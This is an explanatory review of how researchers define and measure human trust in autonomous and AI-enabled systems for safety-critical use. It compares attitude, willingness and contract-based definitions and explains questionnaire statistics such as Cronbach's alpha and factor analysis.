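# Defining Trust in Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems for Safety-Critical Use

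## What the research problem is

Psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and regulators all study trust in autonomous and AI-enabled systems. They want to know when people should depend on a machine that acts or gives advice, and when people actually do. The machine might be a pilot's autopilot, a doctor's scan-reading software or a soldier's drone. People who depend on it too readily miss its errors, and those who depend on it too little lose its benefits, which may include added safety. Few researchers dispute this, but they disagree about what trust is, how to measure it, and what would justify a regulator in concluding that a particular machine deserves it.

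### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A driver hurrying to an airport in an unfamiliar city might use a navigation app. The driver's *trust* is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the app's route when a flight is at stake and nobody can be sure the route is good. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the app, namely how far it deserves the driver's dependence for this task, in this city, with the map data it has. *Reliance* is behaviour, and the driver relies on the app by turning where it indicates.

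Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A driver who thinks poorly of a navigation app may follow it anyway because there is no other guide in the car. Another driver may think the app is excellent but leave it off because they know the road. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a physician relies on a diagnostic system by accepting its predictions, but may have little or no trust in it. Researchers therefore cannot infer trust from usage records alone, or future use from favorable questionnaire answers alone.

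Trust can also differ from trustworthiness because the driver cannot inspect the app. The driver sees a coloured line on a map but not the age of the data behind it. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, point out that a technically sound system can fail to inspire trust when its users cannot assess it, and that users can also trust a system that does not merit it. This limits what researchers can learn by asking people how much they trust something. People's answers reflect the trustworthiness they perceive, and according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), that perception may be wrong.

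*Overtrust* is trust beyond what the system's trustworthiness warrants, as when a driver steers past a "road closed" sign because the app shows a through road. *Undertrust* is less trust than the system warrants, as when the driver dismisses an accurate warning of a traffic jam and misses the flight. *Calibrated trust* matches the system's trustworthiness, so it should vary with the task as trustworthiness does. Benk and colleagues remark that one may trust an experienced dentist with a root canal but not with heart surgery. Similarly, a driver with calibrated trust follows the app through the old city centre but watches the signs on the ring road that opened last month.

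Calibrating people's trust in a system is a different goal from increasing it. For a poor system, better calibration means less trust. Razin and Alexander (2024) wrote *Developing AI Trust* for people who test military equipment. They observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust, and they want testers to assess both trust and trustworthiness accurately, with calibrated trust as the aim.

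### Automation, autonomy and AI

The terms for the machines also need definitions. *Automation* means that a machine performs a function a person used to perform, as when cruise control holds a car at a steady speed. An *autonomous system* can act without direct human control. An *AI-enabled system* has at least one function that depends on AI, usually on a model trained on data.

In ordinary speech, people often use "autonomous" and "AI" interchangeably, but a system can be either one without the other. Máté and colleagues give two examples. An autopilot that follows rules written by engineers is autonomous but does not use AI. A recommendation engine uses AI but is not autonomous, since a person still decides what to watch or buy. A driverless taxi is normally both autonomous and AI-enabled.

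Autonomy and AI make trust difficult in different ways. When a system acts on its own, there may be nobody able to catch a mistake before it does damage. When a system depends on a learned model, its behaviour comes from patterns in data, and engineers cannot predict what it will do in every situation, whereas they often can with a short list of rules. A rule-based autopilot raises mainly the first difficulty, while a system that reads X-rays and gives its results to a radiologist raises mainly the second. If the radiologist is hurried and accepts every result, though, something like the first difficulty returns.

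A use is *safety-critical* if failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. The term depends on how a technology is used, so an image-recognition model that detects pedestrians for a moving car is safety-critical, while a similar model that sorts holiday photographs is not. Cars, aircraft and medical devices therefore need forms of verification that photo-sorting software does not.

### From supervisory control to AI

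The research grew out of work on *supervisory control*, an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it run a process and steps in when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its leading theorist. In a 1978 report on undersea robots, he and William Verplank described ten levels of automation between full human control and full computer control. A supervisor has to judge when to step in, and trust became one explanation of how supervisors make that judgment. In 1987 Bonnie Muir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, applied theories of trust between people to people working with machines. Muir and Neville Moray later had volunteers run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in its automatic pump. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See published a review of the field that researchers still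 treat as a starting point. Research on trust in AI grew as AI became more common. Benk and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase "trust in AI" and got 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020, and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023.

Governments took up the word at about the same time. Razin and Alexander counted 132 mentions of trust in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The report applied the word to operators, managers, the public, hardware, networks and allied countries, whereas Muir had been writing about one operator and one machine.

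### Why theory has been slow to reach practice

In June 2024 the Australian National University held a workshop with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, on how to put theories of trust to work in safety-critical systems. Zena Assaad, in *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, the policy brief that followed, attributes the slow progress to three obstacles:

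- the contexts in which people use these systems vary;
- the systems cover a wide spectrum of technical capability;
- safety-critical work brings requirements of its own.

The participants thought all these problems stemmed from a lack of agreement on what trust means and how to capture it. They thought arguments over semantics were delaying safe use, so the brief recommends a vocabulary for trust in each specific context.

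The brief also raises two more specific problems. First, engineers have traditionally assured safety through predictable, deterministic processes with little room for uncertainty, and these do not suit a system that learns. Second, the law requires makers of safety-critical systems to assure safety, but no law yet requires the wider assurance that a system is trustworthy, so makers have less reason to spend money on it.

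The diagnosis comes from workshop participants in Defence, the defence industry and academia, who had military applications in view. Hospital managers or railway signallers might have put other obstacles first. Assaad states in a disclaimer that the brief summarises opinions expressed at the workshop, with references where the text adds to them. The participants did not measure how slow the transition from theory to practice has been, or test whether these obstacles are the cause.

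Máté and colleagues provide some support. They reviewed 128 works to find out why scholars disagree about the trustworthiness of autonomous systems, and found no widely accepted scheme of characteristics with measures attached. They traced the disagreement to differences in what scholars count as an autonomous system, which aspects of autonomy they stress, whose point of view they take, and how critical the application is and its domain. All but point of view correspond fairly closely to the workshop's list. The support is only partial because the review addresses why academics disagree, not why engineers and regulators are slow to apply academic research. But academics who disagree about which systems they are discussing will have trouble giving others a common method.

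### The size and disorder of the literature

Several figures for the size of the field circulate widely, and they measure different things. The best known comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. There Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI publications from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords. They took most of the keywords from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. They found at least one keyword in 322,209 publications, or about 14 percent. (Razin and Alexander quote this as 14 percent of 322,000 papers, which would make the total about seven times too small.)

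The 14 percent figure shows how far the vocabulary has spread, not the share of AI research that deals with trust. "Trust" is only one of the 13 keywords, and the two most frequent, "reliability" and "robustness", appear in all sorts of technical work. Probasco and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword and found that researchers use the terms loosely. About a third of those that mentioned reliability were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of those that mentioned bias meant a technical component of a model, not unfair treatment of people.

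Benk and colleagues give a better estimate of how many studies measure people's trust in AI. They screened 15,144 records and kept 1,156 empirical articles from 2000 to 2023. They excluded studies of ordinary automated machinery because it does not learn, so their total omits much of the older research.

Newer counts exist, but none directly updates these. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,006 publications from 2019 to 2025 on language models alone, the technology behind chatbots, and reports no consensus on how to put trustworthiness into practice. *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scope, with 34,459 articles from three decades of research on trust of every kind, including trust between people. Researchers at universities and research institutions wrote 98.7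 percent of those articles without a co-author from outside, such as a developer or a policymaker. Authorship is a crude measure of influence, because an engineer can apply a theory without publishing a paper about it. But the figure is consistent with the workshop's view that the theory has developed somewhat apart from the people meant to use it.

Razin and Alexander put the number of definitions of trust in technology at more than a hundred. They credit the figure to the information-systems researcher David Gefen, but the work they list under his name is about online shopping, so the figure is not a reliable count of definitions for autonomous systems. Benk and colleagues cite a firmer count, Sandro Castaldo's analysis of 72 definitions of trust between people. Many researchers do not define trust at all. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review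 of only about thirty articles on trust between people and robots, reports that 29.4 percent of them did not define trust and an equal share used their own definitions.

The figure of "over sixty" questionnaires has a clearer origin in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, for which Razin and Feigh (2023) gathered 173 experimental works on trust in automation, robots and computers, published up to June 2021, and identified 62 distinct questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers had written their own questionnaires, often borrowing questions from existing ones, and many of the 62 had been tested little or not at all. The present number is probably higher, since the count stops in 2021 and new questionnaires had been multiplying for a decade.

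Razin and Feigh are nonetheless more hopeful than their count might suggest. They compared the better-tested questionnaires, grouped what the questions measured under ten factors, and concluded that researchers who use different words often mean the same things. If so, a careful glossary would clear up much of the disorder. But their own survey of the literature includes scholars who define trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a willingness, or reliance itself. The driver who follows a bad app because there is no better one relies on it without having the attitude, so at least some of these scholars disagree about more than words.

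## Competing definitions of trust in machines

Researchers who study trust in AI most often borrow one of two definitions, which treat trust as either an attitude or a willingness. Both definitions are older than the systems being studied. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* (2020) lists the definitions found in a survey of studies on AI-assisted decision making. Nine studies used the attitude definition, five used the willingness definition, and nine other definitions appeared once or twice each. The percentages listed with these counts imply that the survey covered about 80 studies, so about 70 percent of them have no definition on the list.

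The choice between competing definitions of trust matters because, in some cases that affect safety, a person counts as trusting a machine under one definition but not under another. A worked example appears below.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Earlier writers had called trust an expectation, an intention or a behaviour. To reconcile these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a plant operator believes that an automatic controller has kept the pressure steady for a month.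 The operator comes to view the controller favourably, which is trust, then intends to leave it on, and finally does so, which is reliance.

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from the intention to use a machine and from actual use, because factors other than trust also affect behaviour. Operators may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of these factors for trust.

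The attitude can rest on three kinds of information, which Lee and Neville Moray identified in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past record. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. People also infer one from another, as when a good record suggests a sound method. Lee and See argue that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with one. For example, an operator who knows a controller only by its record has no other basis for trusting it after it fails.

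Lee and See also treat trust as partly a feeling. They think that people analyse evidence about a machine and compare it with others of its type, but that emotion influences analysis more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator, interviewed by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge the fire by its colour, sound and smell and felt uncomfortable once computers took those cues away. On this account, a person can accept a machine's statistics and still not trust it.

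Lee and See's definition does not require a person to act on their trust or to have good grounds for it. Someone with a favorable attitude toward a machine that performs poorly still trusts it under this definition. Lee and See treat the match between trust and the machine's capability as a separate matter.

### Trust as a willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which concerns managers and employees, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something important to them, and their willingness does not depend on being able to monitor or control the other. The other must be identifiable, and the trusting party must perceive them as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

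Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from several similar concepts, including predictability and cooperation. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the boss's reaction and will keep bad news to themselves. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because they have no alternative.

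In their model, the trusting party judges the other on three characteristics. *Ability* is skill in the relevant area. *Benevolence* is a wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A mentor who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to a junior colleague might tell management about mistakes the colleague has confessed.

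These perceptions, together with the person's general propensity to trust, produce a level of trust. The person compares this trust with the perceived risk of the situation and takes the risk if the trust is greater. The outcome then changes the perceptions, and the cycle repeats. A supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account is exposed to loss only after actually handing it over. Mayer and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure willingness and risk-taking separately, and they consider willingness the hardest part of the model to measure.

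The model does not fully fit machines. Lee and See match ability to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose. They concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers. The requirement of volition is also a difficulty, because the definition, read strictly, covers a machine only if the user sees it as acting by choice. Later writers have sometimes dropped this condition. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, credits Mayer and colleagues with a definition about "the actions of a machine", words that do not appear in their 1995 definition. Mayer and colleagues themselves warned that their propositions might not hold outside organisations.

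Researchers who study automation prefer to define trust as an "attitude", while those who study human relationships prefer "willingness". Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggest that the preference for "attitude" probably comes from theories of technology acceptance, in which people's attitudes shape their intentions, and their intentions shape whether they use a product.

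### Weighing the attitude against risk

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Trust Us* that the attitude and the willingness are successive steps in one decision. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and use "trust" only for the willingness. A person weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk, then decides whether to trust the system.

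"Perceived risk" has an unusual meaning here. It covers whatever the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help, and the person decides whether to trust the machine by comparing this with what they expect if they use it. In one of the paper's examples, a crash has blocked every lane of a driver's usual route to work, and an excellent navigation system recommends the next exit. The driver wrongly expects to arrive early by staying on the road and late by following the system, so decides not to trust it.

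The driver in this example has misjudged both the road and the system, but people can also make poor choices with an accurate view of the system. They may underrate their own ability to find a route, or dislike risk so much that they choose the worse option. Wisniewski and colleagues do not assume that people calculate averages. One driver may care mainly about the chance of arriving early and another about the chance of arriving late. The intention to use a system is also different from use, since a heavy workload or a configuration error can stop people from using a system they have decided to trust.

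Razin and Feigh describe a questionnaire for air-traffic control whose developers found that operators saw trust as a yes-or-no decision. The operators preferred to rate that decision separately from their beliefs about the system, and most could say how confident they needed to be before they would trust it. This is only slight evidence that operators think of trust this way, because the developers never reported tests of the questionnaire's reliability or validity.

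The Sandia proposal by Wisniewski and colleagues fits Lee and See's definition better than Mayer and colleagues'. Lee and See hold that trust combines with perceived risk, workload and self-confidence to form an intention to rely, and Wisniewski and colleagues only rename these parts. But in Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, willingness comes first, and comparing it with the perceived risk then determines whether the person acts. They also call this willingness an attitude. A surgeon might be generally willing to depend on a robotic instrument but put it aside for one exceptionally dangerous operation. In the 1995 model, the surgeon still trusts the instrument but perceives too much risk to use it, whereas in the Sandia model the surgeon has decided not to trust it. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore reconcile the two definitions partly by changing Mayer and colleagues' definition.

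### Trust that a system will keep a contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from what the user trusts a model to do. They call the expected behaviour a *contract*, though it need not be a legal document. One contract might be that a loan-scoring model gives correct scores, and another that it does not discriminate by race. They took the idea from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, who wrote about trust between people. For a person H, a model M and a contract C, the definitions run as follows:

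- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H distrusts M on C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability.
- H's trust in M to C is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness causes it.

Trust also requires the person to perceive a risk, which means seeing an outcome as both unwelcome and possible. Asking people whether they trust a model on a task where they have nothing to lose therefore does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues applied this standard to seven text datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models. By their rough estimates of effort and stakes, only two or three were suitable for studying trust.

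The causal condition in the last definition separates warranted trust from trust that happens to turn out well. If users trust a model because it has a polished interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, since they would trust a bad model with the same interface. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The change in trust shows how much of the original trust was warranted.

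A contract specifies what a person trusts a system to do, but that trust may still be unfounded. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person's belief that a system will keep a contract may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is. *Trust in AI* (2022) uses the contract to guide an evaluator, who gathers evidence about how a model behaves and estimates the probability that it will keep the contract. This estimate is a judgment of trustworthiness and need not match anyone's willingness to depend on the model. Someone must then combine the estimate with the possible consequences to decide how closely people should supervise the model.

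Jacovi and colleagues exclude from their account trust that comes from confidence in the developer, which they regard as trust between people by proxy. They also count automation as AI only if the user attributes intent to it. This second restriction matters in the dispute over whether people can trust machines at all.

### Power over goals and confidence in intended use

Razin and Feigh chose a broad definition because they wanted to find out what existing questionnaires have in common. They define trust as a state that a person brings about, in which the trusted party has power over some of the person's goals. The person must also believe that they could not get a better net result by pursuing those goals alone. The definition leaves open what kind of state this is, so even reliance can count.

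A person can meet the condition about acting alone while thinking poorly of a machine, as long as they think even less of their own chances without it. The definition therefore includes people who depend on something only because they have nothing better, whom Mayer and colleagues would describe as cooperating without trust. This breadth suits a survey of the field because it excludes little of what researchers have measured. It is less useful to an accident investigator who wants to know whether an operator had confidence in a machine or used it only for lack of an alternative.

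Zena Assaad, the engineering researcher at the Australian National University who ran the June 2024 workshop, treats trust in AI much like trust in any other machine. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad writes that trust in technology is built on confidence that people are using it safely and reliably for its intended purpose. This definition also covers trust among people who never operate the technology. For example, Assaad writes that AI-enabled drones can reach dangerous areas during fires, but their adoption has been slow because communities do not trust them.

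This formula leaves out benevolence, betrayal and a willingness to take risks. It is also not entirely clear whether trust is a property of people or of the machine. Assaad calls trust subjective and socially defined, which places it in people's minds, but the article's introduction says that trust "simply comes down to" how reliably and safely people can use a machine, which is much closer to trustworthiness. The difference matters for the fire drones because a safer drone will not reassure a community that has no way of knowing it is safer.

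### A grid operator who follows advice and doubts it

Suppose a storm has knocked out a transmission line and overloaded a neighbouring one. An operator in the control room has three minutes before the second line also disconnects. An AI adviser recommends opening one switch and closing another to reroute the power. The operator doubts the recommendation because last month the adviser failed to account for a line that was out for maintenance, but there is no time to run a simulation. The operator follows the advice anyway, giving it a 60 percent chance of working, compared with 40 percent for an improvised plan and 5 percent for doing nothing.

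| Definition | Does the operator trust the adviser? | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See: attitude | Only weakly. The operator relies on the adviser mainly because of the emergency. | The operator's attitude, with views of the adviser's performance, process and purpose, separately from use |
| Mayer and colleagues: willingness to be vulnerable | Probably not. A lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. | Willingness to leave switching to the adviser unmonitored; perceived ability, benevolence, integrity and risk; and actual risk-taking |
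| Wisniewski and colleagues: intention | Yes. The operator expects to do better with the adviser than without it. | The decision to follow the advice, after allowing for outside obstacles, and the perceptions behind it |
| Jacovi and colleagues: belief in a contract | Not to give a correct plan, though perhaps to keep some other contract | Belief in each contract, perceived risk, and whether trust changes when the adviser gets better or worse |
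| Razin and Feigh: power over goals | Yes. The adviser has power over the outcome, and the operator expects to do worse alone. | The operator's comparison with acting alone, and several factors drawn from tested questionnaires |
| Assaad: confidence in intended use | Not on this occasion, because the operator lacks that confidence | Confidence that the adviser is safe and reliable in the kind of emergency its designers intended it for |

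Lee and See treat trust as a matter of degree, so the operator's 60 percent might count as modest trust under their definition. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, the verdict depends on whether the operator would have been willing to depend on the adviser with other options available, and on whether the operator sees the adviser as having any volition.

Under the formal definitions of Jacovi and colleagues, the operator neither trusts nor distrusts the adviser to give a correct plan. The operator does not trust it because they do not believe it will reliably do so, and does not distrust it because they have accepted vulnerability to its actions. The definitions have no name for a person who doubts a machine and depends on it anyway, which is a common position in an emergency. The same operator might be quite sure that the adviser will never recommend cutting off a hospital, and would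 then trust it to keep that contract.

Two researchers could therefore observe the same three minutes and report opposite findings. One who counted accepted recommendations would record full trust, while one who gave the operator a questionnaire would record very little. If the grid company saw only the first result, it might conclude that its operators were happy with the adviser, or even trusted it too much, and train them to be more sceptical. But this operator is already sceptical and needs more time, a faster simulation or a better adviser. The company could compare storms with calmer days. If operators with an hour to spare often reject the adviser's plans while their opinion of it stays the same, their compliance in storms is a poor measure of trust.

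### Whether people can only rely on machines

*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) describes the prevailing view among philosophers who write about trust in AI, which implies that the operator cannot trust the adviser, whatever the operator feels. This view rests on a distinction between trust and mere reliance, which Annette Baier drew in 1986 and Hawley later illustrated with a vase. If a friend promises to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If the vase breaks because a shelf collapses, the owner may be upset, but it would be absurd to feel betrayed by the shelf.

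On this view, trusting someone means being open to betrayal as well as disappointment. Only an agent that can make commitments and know that someone is counting on it can betray. Machines can do neither, so people can rely on them but not trust them. The philosopher Karen Jones similarly argues that a trustworthy person must be competent and must treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. The grid adviser does not meet the second condition, because it would produce the same plan whether or not the operator was counting on it.

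Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI models even though the models are tools, so reliance is the wrong word for how people treat them. Experiments reviewed by Li and colleagues support this psychological claim. People applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and behaved generously towards computers in economic games. But a philosopher can accept this evidence and still say that people are making a mistake. The reply also has the awkward implication that if one operator thinks of the adviser as a colleague and another thinks of it as software, the first trusts it and the second merely relies on it, even if they expect the same things of it and use it in the same way.

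People do not treat machines entirely as they treat each other. Lee and See describe an experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to another person, but it always went to an automatic controller. Volunteers' willingness to delegate depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but only when they believed the partner was human. The experimenters suggested that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep it when they use a machine.

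Another reply is that automation carries its designers' intentions, so a user who feels betrayed can blame the designers. But then the user is trusting the designers rather than the machine, which the philosophers can accept.

Sheridan goes further and argues that moral attributes can usefully describe automation as it becomes more intelligent. He adapts six from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, including one that runs from loyalty to betrayal. He takes a machine's loyalty to mean remembering how each user works, adapting to it and anticipating the user's demands. This may be a good aim for designers, but it does not answer the objection, because a machine that forgets a user's preferences has not betrayed anyone in Hawley's sense. Sheridan describes the work as a concept paper without data.

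Donati rejects both the claim that trust has no place in dealings with machines and the attempts to extend theories of human trust to them. In Donati's view, both overlook the moral side of the relationship. A robot surgeon or an autonomous weapon can do grave harm, and dealing with one is morally more complicated than putting books on a shelf. Donati offers this as groundwork for a third position and leaves the details open.

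The objection weakens some definitions more than others. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires benevolence and volition, which are hard to find in a switching adviser. Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude is less vulnerable, since the operator can expect the adviser to help without supposing that it has promised anything. In safety-critical work, the more practical issue is who must answer for a failure. If an adviser blacks out a city, responsibility lies with the people who built it, approved it or put it in the control room, not with the adviser, whether or not the operator's attitude to it counts as trust.

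### Whether trust is one thing

All these definitions try to say what trust is, or at least what it rests on. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI and autonomous systems as a single thing. Tate, who wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, was responding to officials and executives who wanted developers to "build in" trust, an idea he calls "simply wrong".

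His argument starts from trustworthiness, which he defines in three parts. A system is trustworthy to the extent that:

1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do;
2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does not do undesirable things;
3. when it is paired with the people meant to work with it, they dependably employ it correctly.

The last part goes beyond the usual idea of a dependable machine. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. The car may work as its engineers specified, but people are bad at that sort of monitoring. He also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. On this definition, trustworthiness depends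 partly on the users, so a grid adviser that gave excellent advice would still fall short if operators regularly misread it in a storm. Jacovi and colleagues, by contrast, ask only whether the model can keep its contract.

Tate then asks whose trust a system needs. An operator has to depend on it in the right cases. A regulator needs enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified conditions. Tate calls this confidence *assurance* and recommends using assurance cases to provide it. The public wants to know that the system will not harm people who never chose to use it. Evidence that persuades one of these groups may be useless to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This gave regulators no information about the aircraft,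 but it might well have reassured passengers.

This is why Tate thinks developers cannot build trust into a system through design and testing alone. A watchmaker can make a watch accurate without meeting the customer, but to earn the right kind of trust from operators, regulators and the public, developers have to find out by trial and error what each group needs to see, which they cannot do alone. Tate accepts that design affects trust, and he wants designers to anticipate its effects.

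Tate's main distinction, between people with different jobs, is compatible with the view that trust has a single psychology. Razin and Feigh hypothesise that the many versions of trust in the literature are facets of one internal psychological model, and they offer their comparison of questionnaires as evidence. Wisniewski and colleagues likewise conclude that trust in AI "is simpler than it seems". Both papers discuss what happens in the mind of one person who faces one machine, and Razin and Feigh explicitly limit their work to trust that people consciously think about and can report. Even if all operators shared one psychology of trust, a regulator would still need different evidence from what any operator needs.

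Most of these definitions share roughly the same core: someone depends on a system for something important without being certain how it will turn out. This describes the regulator who approves the grid adviser as well as the operator who uses it, but it is too general to guide anyone. It does not help the regulator decide how much evidence to demand, or help the company find out whether its operators follow the adviser from confidence or from lack of time. To be useful, a statement about trust has to specify who trusts the system, to do what and under which conditions. Mayer and colleagues made much the same point about people in 1995, when they wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?"

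## Measuring trust with questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from what people say about a machine, what they do with it, or how their bodies respond while they use it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) matches these methods to the model of trust by Mayer and colleagues. In this scheme, questionnaires can measure a person's general propensity to trust, their view of the machine's trustworthiness, and trust itself. Bodily signals may also reflect trust itself. Behaviour corresponds to a later step in the model, the risk a person takes as a result of trusting.

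Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust in AI. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use them. They are inexpensive, and a researcher who defines trust as an attitude has few other ways to measure it.

### Building a trust questionnaire

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was developed. Jian and colleagues collected words that describe trust and distrust, and had participants rate how closely each word related to one or the other. They then grouped words with similar ratings and used the groups to write 12 statements, or *items*. Five items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive",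 and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

To get a single trust score, a researcher reverses the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then adds up or averages all 12. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because participants' ratings of words for trust and for distrust had correlations of about −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship. These ratings show that people rarely associate the same word with both trust and distrust, but they do not rule out that someone could both trust and distrust the same machine.

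The assumption matters because people with very different views of a machine can get the same score. Suppose an operator who is new to a machine has few opinions about it, and averages 3 on the trust items and 2.6 on the distrust items. A colleague who has used it for years finds it dependable but fears the harm it could do, and averages 5 and 5.4. After the reversal, both score exactly 4 overall. A manager who saw only that score could not tell that the new operator needs practice and the experienced colleague has a safety concern.

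### Internal consistency

A questionnaire has several items because any one answer may be careless or idiosyncratic. Averaging them helps only if they measure the same thing, in which case people who give a high answer to one should tend to give a high answer to the others. This property is *internal consistency*, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r*,

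α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A long questionnaire can have a high alpha partly because of its length. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, twelve items have an alpha of 0.92, while three have an alpha of 0.75. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental questionnaire and 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a higher value suggests that some items are redundant. In the data that Wright and colleagues analysed, answers to "dependable" and "reliable" had a correlation of 0.90, so those two items are nearly redundant.

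A high alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures only one thing. If the seven trust items correlated at 0.7 with each other, as did the five reversed distrust items, and each trust item correlated at 0.4 with each distrust item, the items would clearly form two groups, yet alpha for all 12 would be about 0.93. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) found an alpha of 0.94 in each of two studies with 270 participants. They averaged all 12 items into one score, although their analysis of the first study found two groups of items.

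Razin and Feigh prefer a related statistic, McDonald's omega, because alpha assumes that every item reflects trust equally strongly and omega does not. They note that trust researchers seldom use it. Scharowski and colleagues report both statistics separately for trust and distrust items, with an omega of 0.95 for the trust items and 0.89 for the distrust items.

### Trust and distrust as separate factors

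Researchers use *factor analysis* to find out how many things a questionnaire measures. They assume that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, influence the answers, and work out how many are needed to reproduce the correlations among the items. An item's *loading* is the strength of its relationship to a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings.

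This can be checked by hand on four of Jian's items: that the system is deceptive, underhanded, dependable and reliable. Take the correlation between the first two and multiply it by the correlation between the last two. Then do the same with two correlations that cross the pairs, deceptive with dependable and underhanded with reliable. With one factor, each result is the product of the same four loadings, so the two should agree apart from sampling error. The correlations that Wright and colleagues report, with the distrust answers reversed, give

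- within the pairs: 0.758 × 0.901 = 0.68
- across the pairs: 0.504 × 0.458 = 0.23

A single factor cannot produce both results, but two factors can if the correlation between trust and distrust is about −0.58 (the square root of 0.23/0.68, made negative because the distrust answers were reversed). People who trust a machine more tend to distrust it less, but the relationship is much weaker than the one Jian and colleagues found among words.

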